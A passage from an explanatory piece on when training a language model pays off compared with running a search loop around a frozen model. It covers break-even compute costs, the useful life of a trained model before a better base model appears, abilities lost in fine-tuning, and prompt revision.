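The formula assumes that both systems solve equally many problems. Suppose the loop solves a share d more of them, and each solution is worth V. The break-even point becomes

Q = F / (s − t − dV).

If the loop in the invented example solves 10 percentage points more problems than the trained model, and a solution is worth $10, the advantage of training falls from $1.80 to $0.80 per problem and Q rises to 62,500. If a solution is worth $18 or more, training never pays for itself. A loop therefore suits rare problems of high value. Someone who wants one proof or one faster kernel will never reach 27,800 problems, and a few hundred dollars of search may be cheap for the result. If the trained model solves more problems than the loop, as in CarePilot, d is negative and training pays for itself sooner.

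A trained model also has to stay in use long enough to save the compute spent on training it. At 5,000 problems a month, it takes about five and a half months to reach the break-even point of 27,800 problems. If a better base model appears after four months, the developer has to train again before the first training run has saved as much compute as it used. A loop can usually switch to the new model with little work, although its prompts may need adjusting.

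Users can train a closed model only if its provider offers training, so the choice is often between running a loop around a strong closed model and training a smaller open one. A fair comparison has to include the difference in ability between the two models.

Training can also damage other abilities, and the formula does not account for that loss. In the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, the fine-tuned model could no longer solve seven chained questions that it could solve before, and it could solve three new ones. Their RL version solved more chained questions over 64 attempts but was slightly less accurate on a single attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%. A developer who trains for one task has to retest the others. With a loop, the developer can undo a change by removing a bad note or restoring an old prompt.

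Some lessons also carry over to new tasks without training. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revised the prompt of one frozen agent for simulated household tasks. The success rate rose by 9.7 percentage points, as the agent solved 20 tasks it had previously failed and failed 7 it had previously solved. Revising the prompt takes model calls in advance, so the break-even rule still applies, but it can use far less compute than a training run.

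When demand is uncertain, a developer can start with the search loop and save its successful runs. If the number of problems grows large enough, the developer can then train on those runs. Unlike the trained weights, the saved runs remain useful when a new base model replaces the old one.
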